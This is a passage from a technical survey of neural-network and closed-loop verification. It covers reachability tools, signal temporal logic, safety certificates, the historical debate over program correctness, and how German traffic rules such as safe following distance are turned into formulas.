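| Tool | Proved | Violated | Unsettled | No result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| CORA | 13 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| immrax | 5 | 1 | 0 | 17 |

One of immrax's five proofs, for the attitude of a rotating body, is uncertain because the report lists the property as verified in its text but as falsified in its results table.

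Most of the properties need only one "always" or one "eventually" operator, such as staying inside a box for 20 seconds, reaching a target within 10, or avoiding an unsafe region for 3. The longest horizon is 40 seconds. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The tools settled essentially the same instances as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some.

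Most answers took less than ten seconds, but the exceptions show how much results can depend on the tool and the size of the initial set. In one benchmark, the task is to prove that a quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches a given altitude band and stays there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach proved it only for an initial set one hundredth as wide in each varying dimension.

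The training method greatly affected verification time in a navigation benchmark where a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 seconds for a controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

No tool fully solved two of the benchmarks. One was CartPole, in which the controller must balance a pole on a cart and keep the pole within 0.001 of upright between seconds 8 and 10. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the verifier must analyze 500 control cycles. CORA succeeded only after the initial set was shrunk to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

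The other unsolved benchmark limits a spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the craft it is docking with. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the nonlinear specification, but there are at least two other difficulties. CORA's reachable set diverged over the 40 seconds, although simulated runs looked stable. The property also has almost no margin at the start. In the worst corner of the initial set, the speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a small over-approximation prevents a proof. JuliaReach proved the property when the range of initial velocities was halved.

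Violations are usually easier to prove. CORA first simulates random runs and, if one breaks the rule, computes a narrow reachable set around it. The second step is needed because ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

### Evaluating a formula over reachable sets

Checking that the reachable set avoids a region is not enough for richer STL formulas. The robustness value from the previous section is defined for a single trace, but a sequence of reachable sets contains infinitely many traces. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016) showed how to check STL formulas on such a sequence by reducing continuous time to discrete steps. They translate the formula into reachset temporal logic, whose basic statements concern all states in a set. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) added automatic refinement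 of the sets for linear systems.

Other methods keep the STL formula and allow more than two truth values. A predicate such as x > 1 is true at a given time if it holds for every state in the reachable set, false if it holds for none, and unknown otherwise. "And", "or" and the temporal operators then combine these values. For example, "false and unknown" is false, while "true and unknown" is unknown.

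Lercher and Althoff (2024), in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, add a fourth truth value, "inconclusive", for times that the tool has not computed yet. In their introductory example, x starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and grows at a rate between 0.9 and 1.1 per second. The property F[0,5] x > 1 requires x to exceed 1 at some time in the first five seconds. After the tool has computed one second, the verdict is inconclusive. From about second 1.67, even the lowest reachable value of x exceeds 1, so the tool can report "true" without computing the rest of the five seconds.

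This method can fail to prove true properties, because it needs a single moment at which all runs satisfy the predicate. Suppose the property is instead that x lies between 1 and 1.5 at some time in the first five seconds. Every run passes through that band, but the reachable set is always at least 1 wide, so it never fits inside and the verdict is "unknown". Splitting the initial interval into ten pieces gives sets narrow enough to prove the property for each piece.

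Lercher and Althoff tested their method on a bouncing ball and on motion plans for a car, among other systems. The car had to avoid other vehicles for four seconds and at some point enter the right lane and stay there for a second:

(G[0,4] position outside occupied areas) ∧ (F[0,4] G[0,1] position in the right lane)

After computing one second of motion, the tool rejected the plan to stay in the middle lane. It proved the property for the lane change after computing four seconds. A simple feedback rule rather than a neural network steered this car, but the method works with reachable sets from any source.

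An "unknown" verdict means that some set is too large, and recomputing all of them with smaller time steps wastes effort. Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, label each uncertain value with the sets that caused it and refine only those. They tested this on a two-variable oscillator and the formula

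G[0,1] (G[0,2] ¬p ∧ (q → F[1,2] w)),

where p, q and w each mean that the state is in a certain region. Over the first seven seconds, refinement cut the time with an unknown verdict from 4.5 seconds to 0.5. For the verdict at second 3, their method took 0.76 seconds, compared with 16.1 for Lercher and Althoff's method in CORA. Much of that gap comes from the software. When Besset and colleagues programmed the incremental method in their own tool, it took 4.15 seconds, so selective refinement itself made the check about five times as fast.

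Reachable sets can also confirm the result of a search that used only samples. In *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tune a system's parameters by following the gradient of robustness values on simulated runs. They then verify the tuned system with Lercher and Althoff's method. One of their systems is a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a conventional controller. It must stay below 1.4 metres throughout, above 0.9 metres after the first second, and almost level from second 3 to second 5. The tuning simulations advance one second at a time, so they could easily miss a brief violation between steps.

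### Compiling the formula into the network

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, turn the formula itself into a ReLU network. The robustness value consists of maxima and minima, and ReLU can compute both exactly:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If a = 3 and b = 5, the first line gives 3 + 2 = 5 and the second gives 3 − 0 = 3. Longer lists need several rounds of pairwise comparisons. For example, "always" over four readings takes two minima in one layer and the minimum of those two in the next.

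If another ReLU network models the plant, the whole problem can be written as a single feed-forward network whose input is the initial state. Alternating copies of the controller and the plant model, one pair per cycle, compute the states at all sampled times. The layers for the formula then turn those states into one output, the robustness value ρ. An ordinary verifier only has to prove that ρ > 0 for every initial state.

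Unlike the set-based method, this network computes ρ separately for each run, so different runs can satisfy an "eventually" at different times. In the example with the band between 1 and 1.5, the maximum over time would be positive for every run if the samples were close enough together, but the verifier's bounds may still be too loose to prove this.

The network also grows with the horizon. For the cruise control benchmark, 50 copies of the controller would contain 5,000 hidden units, not counting the units that model the cars. Taking the minimum over 51 sampled moments would add six layers. Air drag in that benchmark depends on the square of the speed, which a ReLU network can only approximate, so a sound proof would also need a bound on the approximation error. The formula covers only the sampled moments, so the times between them need a separate argument.

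For controllers with other activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If ρ is 0.6 at one initial state and can change by at most 3 per unit of distance, ρ stays positive for all initial states less than 0.2 away. The neighborhoods around enough such points can cover the whole initial set. A long horizon tends to make the constant large, which requires the points to be very close together.

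A related question is whether any controller could satisfy a formula. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, work backward from the target regions to find the initial states from which one could. For a task such as "visit A and visit B within the time limit", they have to consider the order of visits. A robot might have time to reach either place but not both, so computing the two sets of initial states separately and taking their overlap is not enough. To get answers quickly, they train a network to approximate the result. The training penalises errors in the unsafe direction but cannot exclude them, so these answers are not proofs.

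### Limits on what any tool can decide

If the controller and the plant are both ReLU networks, the closed loop resembles a recurrent network, since the plant carries information from one cycle to the next. As with recurrent networks, verification is therefore decidable for a fixed number of cycles but may not be for an unlimited number.

Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as the reversal of a bouncing ball's velocity when it hits the ground. Verifying them is also undecidable in general. Lercher and Althoff point out that some incompleteness is therefore unavoidable for any method that verifies such systems through their reachable sets.

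For some systems, a proof can still cover unlimited time. In the example where each cycle halves x, exact bounds show that all states between −1 and 1 move to states between −0.5 and 0.5. Because the new range lies inside the original one, no later cycle can move x outside the original range, so computing one cycle is enough to prove the property for all time.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

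A barrier certificate generalises this argument. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is still at most 0 after one cycle.

By induction, B never becomes positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. In the example, B(x) = |x| − 1 works. The verifier only has to prove that |2x + u| ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a ReLU verifier can check this directly. If the property also has to hold between control updates, the third condition must cover those moments too.

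A Lyapunov function proves that the system approaches a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. In the example, |x| is such a function, because it halves in each cycle. Near the target, the decrease becomes too small to prove with even slightly loose bounds, so verifiers usually exclude a small area around the target. The guarantee applies to an initial state if every state with the same or a lower value of the function lies within the region checked.

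For complicated systems, developers often train the certificate as a second network. Training produces only a candidate, so the verifier must then prove that the conditions hold for the certificate, the controller and the plant model together. This proof is an ordinary network verification problem with a short horizon. Kaulen and colleagues report that the clipping technique in α,β-CROWN can more than halve both the problem size and the running time for neural Lyapunov functions.

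Certificates avoid the error that builds up from cycle to cycle, but the verifier has to cover a whole region of states instead of the narrower set that runs visit. Someone also has to find a suitable function. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) notes that barriers remain difficult to construct, and that one type designed to tolerate measurement errors may not exist if those errors are large. Failure to find a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe.

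### When the plant model is wrong

All these proofs concern the model of the plant. Suppose the real plant in the halving example changes x to 2.6x + u instead of 2x + u. The network still outputs −1.5x, so each cycle multiplies x by 1.1. A run that starts at 1 passes 2 in the eighth cycle, even though the proof for the original model is correct.

Seemingly minor details can also reverse a verdict. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum benchmark, the three tools that updated the control every 0.05 seconds proved the property. Immrax assumes that the network updates the control continuously, and under that assumption the controller violates its specification. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot can choose among several accelerations after most advisories. The full specification covers every choice, but the tools fixed one rule for choosing. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet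 per second, the property holds if the pilot always picks the middle value and fails if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

Verifiers can allow for modelling error by adding an unknown but bounded disturbance w to the model. If the real plant in the halving example changes x to 2.2x + u, the error is at most 0.2 as long as |x| ≤ 1. With |w| ≤ 0.2, a state in that range moves to one of at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 in magnitude, so the proof also covers the real plant. For 2.6x + u, the disturbance could reach 0.6, and 0.5 + 0.6 is more than 1, so the proof correctly fails.

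Lin and colleagues treat perception errors in the same way. In one of their examples, a taxiing aircraft uses a network to estimate its position and heading from camera images. They represent the estimate as the true state plus a bounded error, and use a network verifier to bound a neural controller's outputs for every error within the limit. They then work backward from the failure states to find all the initial states from which the worst errors could cause a failure. This analysis requires a limit on the estimation error rather than a mathematical description of every image. A limit taken from test images may be too low for fog or an unfamiliar runway. A much higher limit makes the proof cover more conditions, but there may then be no state that the verifier can prove safe.

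Some methods don't need equations for the plant. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) requires only a simulator and a limit on disturbances such as wind. The method splits a task like "deliver to one place, then another, and never fly over these buildings" into steps that each reach one region and avoid others. It then uses reachability analysis to look for a sequence of trained controllers that completes all the steps. Because the guarantee depends on the simulator, Wang and colleagues also ran the controllers on ground robots under conditions the model left out, such as a slippery floor.

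A monitor can detect some of these mismatches during operation. If an accurately measured state lies outside the reachable set computed for that moment, the model or its disturbance limit must be wrong, and the proof no longer applies to that run. A state inside the set does not confirm the model, since a wrong model can match the plant's behavior for a while.

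## Why the property must be stated before it can be checked

The closed-loop proofs above depend as much on the property as on the model of the plant. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) list three inputs that a verifier needs to produce a yes-or-no result: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ. For a single pass through a network, the set of allowed inputs takes the place of E.

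"Satisfies" is a relation between a network and a property. Calling a network "verified" without naming the property is like calling a rope "longer" without saying what it is longer than. The claim is incomplete, so no computation can determine whether it is true.

A proof also establishes only the formula and its consequences. For the small network from the second section, a proof of y ≤ 2.5 implies y ≤ 3, but it does not show that y is never negative. That is true because y is the sum of two ReLU outputs, but it needs a separate argument.

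Many program analysers check for division by zero or reads beyond the end of an array without the user writing a property. The tools' developers wrote these properties beforehand, because nearly every program should satisfy them. A comparable default for a neural network is that no output is ever infinite, but a network can satisfy this property and still be wrong on every input.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

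Suppose a programmer wants to verify a sorting program and specifies that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the verifier correctly reports "proved".

The programmer could add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. For the input 3, 1, 3, this still allows the output 1, 3. If the specification also requires each number to occur as often as it does in the input, the only correct output is 1, 3, 3. If the program sorts patient records by age, even this specification doesn't determine the order of two patients of the same age.

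Ladkin (2019) points out in the mailing-list post *Fetzer* that every program meets a specification logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. Properties of neural networks can be nearly as weak. A network that always advises a strong left turn satisfies the ACAS Xu property φ3, which only rules out "clear of conflict". A classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust around every picture.

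One way to find such gaps in a specification is to deliberately break the program and check whether it still passes. In *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, Bugrara (2019) proposes this for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. For example, if a sorting program altered to return an empty list still passes, the specification is too weak. The test finds only the gaps that the alterations expose.

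The input condition can also be narrower than the real task. For one contract, Bugrara could not quickly work out the longest input for which the proof would succeed, and set an arbitrary limit of 2¹⁶ bytes. The proof does not cover longer inputs, although the contract accepts them.

### Smith and the rising moon

Computer scientists and philosophers argued about these limits long before anyone verified neural networks. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) describes a program for factoring a number C. Its specification is "produce A and B such that A × B = C". Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. Smith then requires that neither factor be 1, but −1 and −14 still pass. Excluding negative numbers too would make the specification impossible to meet for 13, which is prime.

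Smith concluded that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. When they disagree, there is no general reason to trust the specification more. He wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He still thought such proofs useful, because attempting one forces people to spell out their assumptions and reveals many bugs.

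A second gap lies between the formal model and the world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles when its radar picked up the rising moon. The program had worked as its designers intended, but their model left out the moon. Smith argues that a formal specification and proof would probably not have helped, since the same people would have written the specification from the same model.

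Specifications can also be too strict. Smith imagines a contract that requires a refrigerator to keep its inside between 3 and 6 degrees. A good refrigerator fails this requirement when it is unplugged, even though a cold plastic bag could meet it.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Six years earlier, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), had attacked program verification on different grounds. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use the result, and that nobody would do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They predicted that a verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program.

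They also raised what they called a fundamental logical objection. The requirement for a program starts out informal and the program is formal, so at least one step between them is informal and no proof covers it. This step is large for real software. The French National Railroad's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and specifications of working systems could change daily.

*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) quotes a reply that Maurer published in the same year as the attack. Maurer argued that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces because people trust the compiler, and that they could come to trust verifiers in the same way. Maurer accepted the need for an informal argument that the specification meets the user's expectations, but held that a formal argument that the program meets the specification is also needed.

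Leslie Lamport, commenting later on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, thought the paper made excellent observations but compared sensible engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. Later events also contradicted the prediction. By 2009, Asperti and colleagues could cite verified compilers and verified parts of operating systems. De Millo and Lipton still defended the paper in a 2021 discussion, according to Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021).

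The complaint that nobody reads verification proofs is much weaker for neural networks, because a small program can check a certificate that no person would read. But translating the intended behavior into a specification is still an informal step. A developer of statistical software, in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor* supporting De Millo and colleagues, distinguished bugs in a program from errors in its specification. Checking the program against the specification cannot reveal errors in the specification itself, because the program does exactly what the specification requires.

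### Fetzer and the physical machine

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program running on a computer, which is a physical process. He reasoned that only experience can show how a physical process behaves, so no proof can guarantee a program's performance.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) replied that the field had never promised such a guarantee, and called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that he was criticizing a real position, held by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that people quoting Hoare's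 sentence had left out the words "in any given environment". With those words, Hoare's claim already depends on something like Seshia and colleagues' E.

In the most useful reply, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) treated verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a model holds for the physical system to the extent that the model matches it, and models of computers usually match well. The rounding errors described in the third section make the match imperfect, but a verifier can partly allow for them.

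Barwise thought a bigger problem was that proving that a program computes algorithm A is of little use if the job needs a different algorithm, and that a system's users and surroundings are much harder to model than the computer. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories, later made a similar point in a magazine column that egdaylight quotes, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

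### Before training, before a proof, before an action

Someone must state a property before anyone can check it, but they can do so after the system is built. How early they must state it depends on how it will be used.

Developers must state a property before training only if they want to train the network to satisfy it, as with the image classifiers trained for a particular ε. Otherwise, the property can be written at any time before the verifier runs. The ACAS Xu networks have not changed since 2017, so anyone with the files could write an eleventh property now and check it on the same weights. If the network violates the property, the developers can retrain it, but they cannot change the advice it has already given.

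When auditing a log, an engineer can also state a property after the run, provided that the log contains the signals the property refers to. The section on monitors used a log with gaps of 9, 6, 4, 3, 6 and 8 metres. If an engineer decides a week later that the gap should never be below 5 metres, a monitor can still find the violations at seconds 2 and 3. It cannot check a new rule about brake lights if nobody recorded them.

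A monitor can block an action only if the property is stated before the action happens. The property must also cover events that come before the harm. For example, a rule that a car violates only when it collides cannot prevent the collision, so the rule has to refer to something earlier, such as a shrinking gap between the car and an obstacle.

If an engineer studies a network, writes a property that it seems to satisfy and then proves it, the proof is as valid as if the property had been written first. The property holds for every input in the range the proof covers. The order does matter for tests. Suppose the smallest gap in 100 recorded runs is 6.9 metres, and the engineer then writes the rule "the gap is always at least 6.9 metres". All 100 runs pass, but only because the engineer chose the number to fit them, so testing the rule requires new runs.

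A property copied from a system's behaviour is also poor at revealing mistakes. De Millo and colleagues argued that a match between program and specification has value only if people derived the two independently. Their claim is probably too strong, since a proof can show that a pattern seen in a few runs holds in every run. But if the network was wrong in those few runs, the property may record the error.

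### Borrowing the standard from another output

Several common questions do not need a complete specification because they compare one output with another. The most familiar is whether a network gives nearby inputs the same class as the original input, a property called local robustness.

To specify local robustness, someone has to choose the original inputs, the distance measure and ε, but nobody has to define the class, because the network supplies the label. The label can also come from a person. In one example from Alberti and colleagues, it comes from a labelled dataset. A misclassified picture then fails at once, because the region being checked includes the picture itself.

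Monotonicity compares two runs of the same network. A bank might require that a higher income never lowers a credit score when everything else stays the same. Suppose the score for income i and debt d is

ReLU(i − d) − 0.5·ReLU(i − 2).

With debt fixed at 4, raising income from 2 to 3 lowers the score from 0 to −0.5. This pair is a counterexample, even though nobody has said what either score should be. The bank did have to decide which input matters, in which direction, and over what range. A network that gives everyone the same score would satisfy the property.

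A simple fairness property requires the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex. Someone must choose that attribute and decide what "differ only" means. A network that never receives the applicant's sex passes automatically. If it uses occupation, it may pass and still treat men and women differently on average, because the property compares only applicants with the same occupation.

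A developer who compresses a network may want to prove that the small version is equivalent to the original, which then serves as the standard. In an example from Alberti and colleagues, the first outputs of two networks must differ by at most 0.125 for every input of five numbers between 0 and 1. The reference network, the tolerance and the input range are fixed before the check. A copy that satisfies the property can still repeat every error of the reference.

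A small difference in scores can also change a decision. If the tolerance applies to every output, scores of 0.5 and 0.6 could become 0.6 and 0.5. The decision is certain to stay the same only if the original's top score leads by more than 0.25, twice the tolerance.

### Networks as terms of a specification

A formula can also use a network in place of a definition that nobody can write. Let D be a network that detects pedestrians and B a network that decides whether to brake. The property could be:

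for every image x in the range: if D(x) reports a pedestrian, then B(x) brakes.

Here D's weights, not a formula, define a pedestrian. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a single query to name both networks, and CAISAR also allows one network's output to be another's input. In an example from Alberti and colleagues, the verifier must prove that the second network in such a chain still outputs the correct class when the first network's input changes slightly.

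The range of images and the weights of the detector D are fixed beforehand, so D's mistakes are fixed too. If D misses a pedestrian in dark clothes, the property's condition is false and the property holds whatever the network B does. A proof therefore covers only what D detects, and only tests on labelled images can estimate how well that matches real pedestrians. Using D moves the problem of recognising pedestrians to a separate network, which can be an advantage if many people have tested D. It is less useful if D and B learned from the same pictures and make the same mistakes.

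### Finding the number in a template

An engineer may know the form of a property but not the right number. A template leaves the number open, as in "the gap always exceeds c":

G[0,5] (g > c).

Suppose a verifier computes the reachable set of a car for five seconds, and the smallest gap in it is 6.2 metres. If the property requires a gap of more than c metres, the margin is 6.2 − c. The property therefore holds for every c below 6.2, and the verifier doesn't have to run again for each one.

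If the minimum gap over all runs is exactly 6.2, the property "the gap exceeds c" fails for c = 6.2 but holds for every smaller c, so there is no largest c for which it holds. If the property is instead "the gap is at least c", the largest value is 6.2.

The reachable set is usually an over-approximation, so the true minimum gap may be higher than the computed one. Suppose the computed minimum is 6.2 metres and the smallest gap in a simulated run is 6.9 metres. The run refutes "exceeds c" for every c of 6.9 or more, so the true minimum lies between 6.2 and 6.9. The engineer can narrow this range by splitting the initial set. If the two halves give minimum gaps of 6.6 and 7.4, the lower value is the bound for the whole set, and the true minimum lies between 6.6 and 6.9.

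The two limits are sometimes equal. For the small network from the second section, splitting proved y ≤ 2 and one input gives y = 2, so 2 is the smallest c for which the template y ≤ c holds.

The engineer still had to decide that the gap matters, that the rule applies at every moment, and which five seconds and starting states it covers. The result is also only a measurement, so the verifier has no basis for judging whether it is safe that a car at 30 metres per second covers 6.6 metres in 0.22 seconds.

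With two unknown numbers, there may be no single best answer. Consider the template "whenever the gap is below c, it is at least c again within d seconds". On the six recorded gaps from the earlier example, checked from second 0 to second 3, the highest possible c for each d is as follows:

| Recovery time d | Highest c |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 3 metres |
| 1 second | 4 metres |
| 2 seconds | 6 metres |
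| 4 seconds | 8 metres |

Raising c or shortening d makes the rule stricter, so someone has to choose between them. A later section describes methods that learn such templates from recorded behaviour.

Beaudin and colleagues, whose tuning method appeared in the previous section, instead keep the formula fixed and adjust the system. In a standard model of enzyme activity, for example, one concentration exceeds 4.5, so they search for new values for 14 reaction parameters that keep it at or below that limit. A template search would keep the old values and report a limit above 4.5.

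### Leaving part of a formula blank

In temporal-logic query checking, the user supplies a finite model of a system and a formula with a placeholder for a whole subformula. The query checker then looks for combinations of atomic propositions that make the completed formula true. Huang and Cleaveland (2020) trace the method to work by Chan in the early 2000s in *Temporal-Logic Query Checking over Finite Data Streams*.

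Suppose a driver-assistance system has three atomic propositions, "warning", "braking" and "turning", and moves between four states:

- From the idle state, it can stay idle or go to "warning".
- From "warning", it goes to "warning and braking".
- From "warning and braking", it goes to "braking".
- From "braking", it returns to idle.

In the query G(warning → X ?), the "?" stands for a formula that is always true one step after a warning. The next state is either "warning and braking" or "braking", so the strongest answer is "braking and not turning". Weaker answers such as "braking" are also correct, and so is "true", which is useless. Query checkers therefore usually search for the strongest answers.

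Some queries have several answers. For example, a run may reach A at one moment and B at another, so "A" and "B" can each answer the query "eventually ?" even if "A and B" does not.

Trying every candidate soon becomes impossible, because three atomic propositions allow 256 logically different combinations and five allow about 4.3 billion. For linear temporal logic, Huang and Cleaveland instead translate the query into an automaton, an abstract machine that reads runs, and keep the placeholder on its transitions. Once a candidate fills the placeholder, the automaton accepts exactly the infinite runs that violate the completed formula. The candidate is a solution if the system has no such run.

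The user chooses the form of the formula and the propositions it can use. If the car also jerks the steering wheel after every warning, but no proposition describes this, the method cannot report it. A neural controller has infinitely many possible inputs, so someone must also divide its states into a finite number of groups before using this method, and a poor division can hide important behaviour.

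### Computing a set for a person to inspect

A reachability tool can also run without a property and show its result to an engineer, who may notice that a car drifts towards the kerb even if they never wrote a rule about kerbs. Someone must still choose the starting states, the time limit, the model and what to display beforehand. Nobody can view a quadrotor's 12 state variables at once, so the engineer sees two or three at a time and may miss a problem that depends on a fourth.

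The tool can also work backwards from an output to the inputs that produce it. For ACAS Xu, an engineer could fix the speeds and headings, then colour every intruder position for which the network advises "clear of conflict". A coloured patch close by and directly ahead would look wrong. The engineer has to choose the output and the fixed values first, and the picture may differ at other speeds.

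Approximation can make both kinds of picture inaccurate. An over-approximation may show a patch that the network never produces, while an under-approximation, which contains only confirmed points, may omit one that it does produce. Two engineers can also look at the same picture and disagree about whether the network's behavior is acceptable. Once they agree that "clear of conflict" must never appear within a certain distance, they have a property that a verifier can check at every speed.

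## Writing specifications for open-ended tasks

Engineers can write rules for ACAS Xu as inequalities over distances, angles and speeds, but they have no such formula for a network that recognises pedestrians. Recognising pedestrians is an open-ended task, meaning that nobody has listed or formally defined the possible inputs and acceptable outputs.

A specification can be hard to write because a definition is missing, there is no reliable model of the network's surroundings, a rule needs exceptions that nobody foresaw, or two reasonable requirements conflict.

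### Recognising a pedestrian

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers. A formula that defines "this image shows a pedestrian" in terms of those numbers would have to be true for a child in a raincoat and for a man carrying a ladder, but false for a poster of that man. Seshia and colleagues say that specifications for components that learn such tasks are hard to write, and perhaps impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human.

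In practice, verifiers use labelled images instead of a definition and check local robustness around each one. Even with 10,000 labelled photographs, a picture of the same street taken one second after one of them almost certainly lies outside every region checked.

Seshia and colleagues propose writing the specification for the whole vehicle rather than for the detector alone. The requirement that a moving car keep a minimum distance from any object refers to positions rather than pixels, and applies whether or not the object is a pedestrian. Engineers can then work out what the detector has to do. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared and must stop at least 2 metres from any object. It needs 15 metres to stop, plus another 7.5 metres if braking starts half a second after the detector's report. The detector must therefore report every object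 in the car's path before the gap falls below 24.5 metres. It may mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian, or miss someone 60 metres away, without breaking this requirement.

But to prove that the detector meets the requirement, a verifier needs a description of every image the camera could produce with an object 24.5 metres ahead, in any weather and light. That description is part of the environment model and is probably as hard to write as the missing definition. Engineers can instead assume a limit on the detector's error, as in the taxiing aircraft example, but only tests can support that limit.

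Other road users are also hard to model. Seshia and colleagues point out that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter. Verifiers usually handle unknown behaviour by allowing all of it. But if other drivers may do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car, and no controller can be verified as safe. Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest finding assumptions under which the car is safe and monitoring whether they hold during the drive. One assumption might be that no oncoming car crosses the centre line. The monitor can detect when this assumption fails, but by then the car may not have time to react.

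### A safe distance, from statute to formula

Traffic law looks like an easier case, because legislators have already written the rules down. German law requires drivers, "as a rule", to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to pull up safely "even if it suddenly slows down or stops". Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, combined this text with court decisions and lawyers' advice. They first restated each rule in precise German-law terms that a lawyer could check, and then translated it into metric temporal logic. In slightly simplified notation, the safe-distance rule is

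G(same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in) → safe_distance).

Two of the operators refer to the past. O[0,3] ("once") means "at some time in the last 3 seconds", and P ("previously") means "at the previous step". The part in the inner brackets is therefore true at the moment another car starts to cut in. The formula requires a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began cutting in during the last 3 seconds. The sentence in the statute does not mention cutting in, although "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions.

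The exception to the safe-distance rule requires a definition of a cut-in. Maierhofer and colleagues count a car as cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the lane of the car behind and points towards that lane. Under this definition, a car that weaves along the lane marking begins a new cut-in each time it turns back, so the driver behind may follow too closely for as long as the weaving lasts. If a car changes lanes slowly, however, the exception can expire while that car is still halfway between lanes.

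So far the formula gives only the rule's logical structure. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, call this step codification. The next step, concretisation, gives vague terms such as "safe distance" a measurable meaning. Maierhofer and colleagues use the formula

d = v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v·t,

where v and w are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a and b are their strongest braking, and t is the follower's reaction time. The first term is the follower's braking distance, the second is the leader's, and the third is the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake. They set a to 10 metres per second squared, b to 10.5 and t to 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres.

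Other researchers chose different values. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, set the reaction time to 1 second. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses braking values that roughly reproduce a German rule of thumb, which takes half the speed in kilometres per hour as a distance in metres. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) quotes the German statute but applies an American recommendation of three seconds' travel, because its data come from the United States. At 108 km/h, the results differ by a factor of eight:

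| Meaning of "safe distance" | Metres |
|---|---|
| Formula above, reaction time 0.3 seconds | 11 |
| Formula above, reaction time 1 second | 32 |
| Half the speed in km/h | 54 |
| Three seconds' travel | 90 |

The first value also depends on assumptions about the environment. It is based on the leading car taking 43 metres to stop. If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops at once, the second term disappears and the follower needs a gap of 54 metres. It is unclear whether the statute's phrase "suddenly … stops" covers this case. If worn tyres limit the follower's braking to 8 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 22 metres even when the leader brakes normally. Esterle and colleagues note that the maximum braking is not clearly defined and may change with the road surface.

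Formulas can also contain mistakes. A related rule forbids braking sharply without reason. Maierhofer and colleagues' printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form "if the car is slowing down, then …". Such a statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a car that isn't slowing down would count as braking unnecessarily. The definition needs "and" instead of "if … then". Their program presumably used the intended meaning, since they found that 94.93% of vehicles obeyed the rule.

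### Vague terms and conflicting rules

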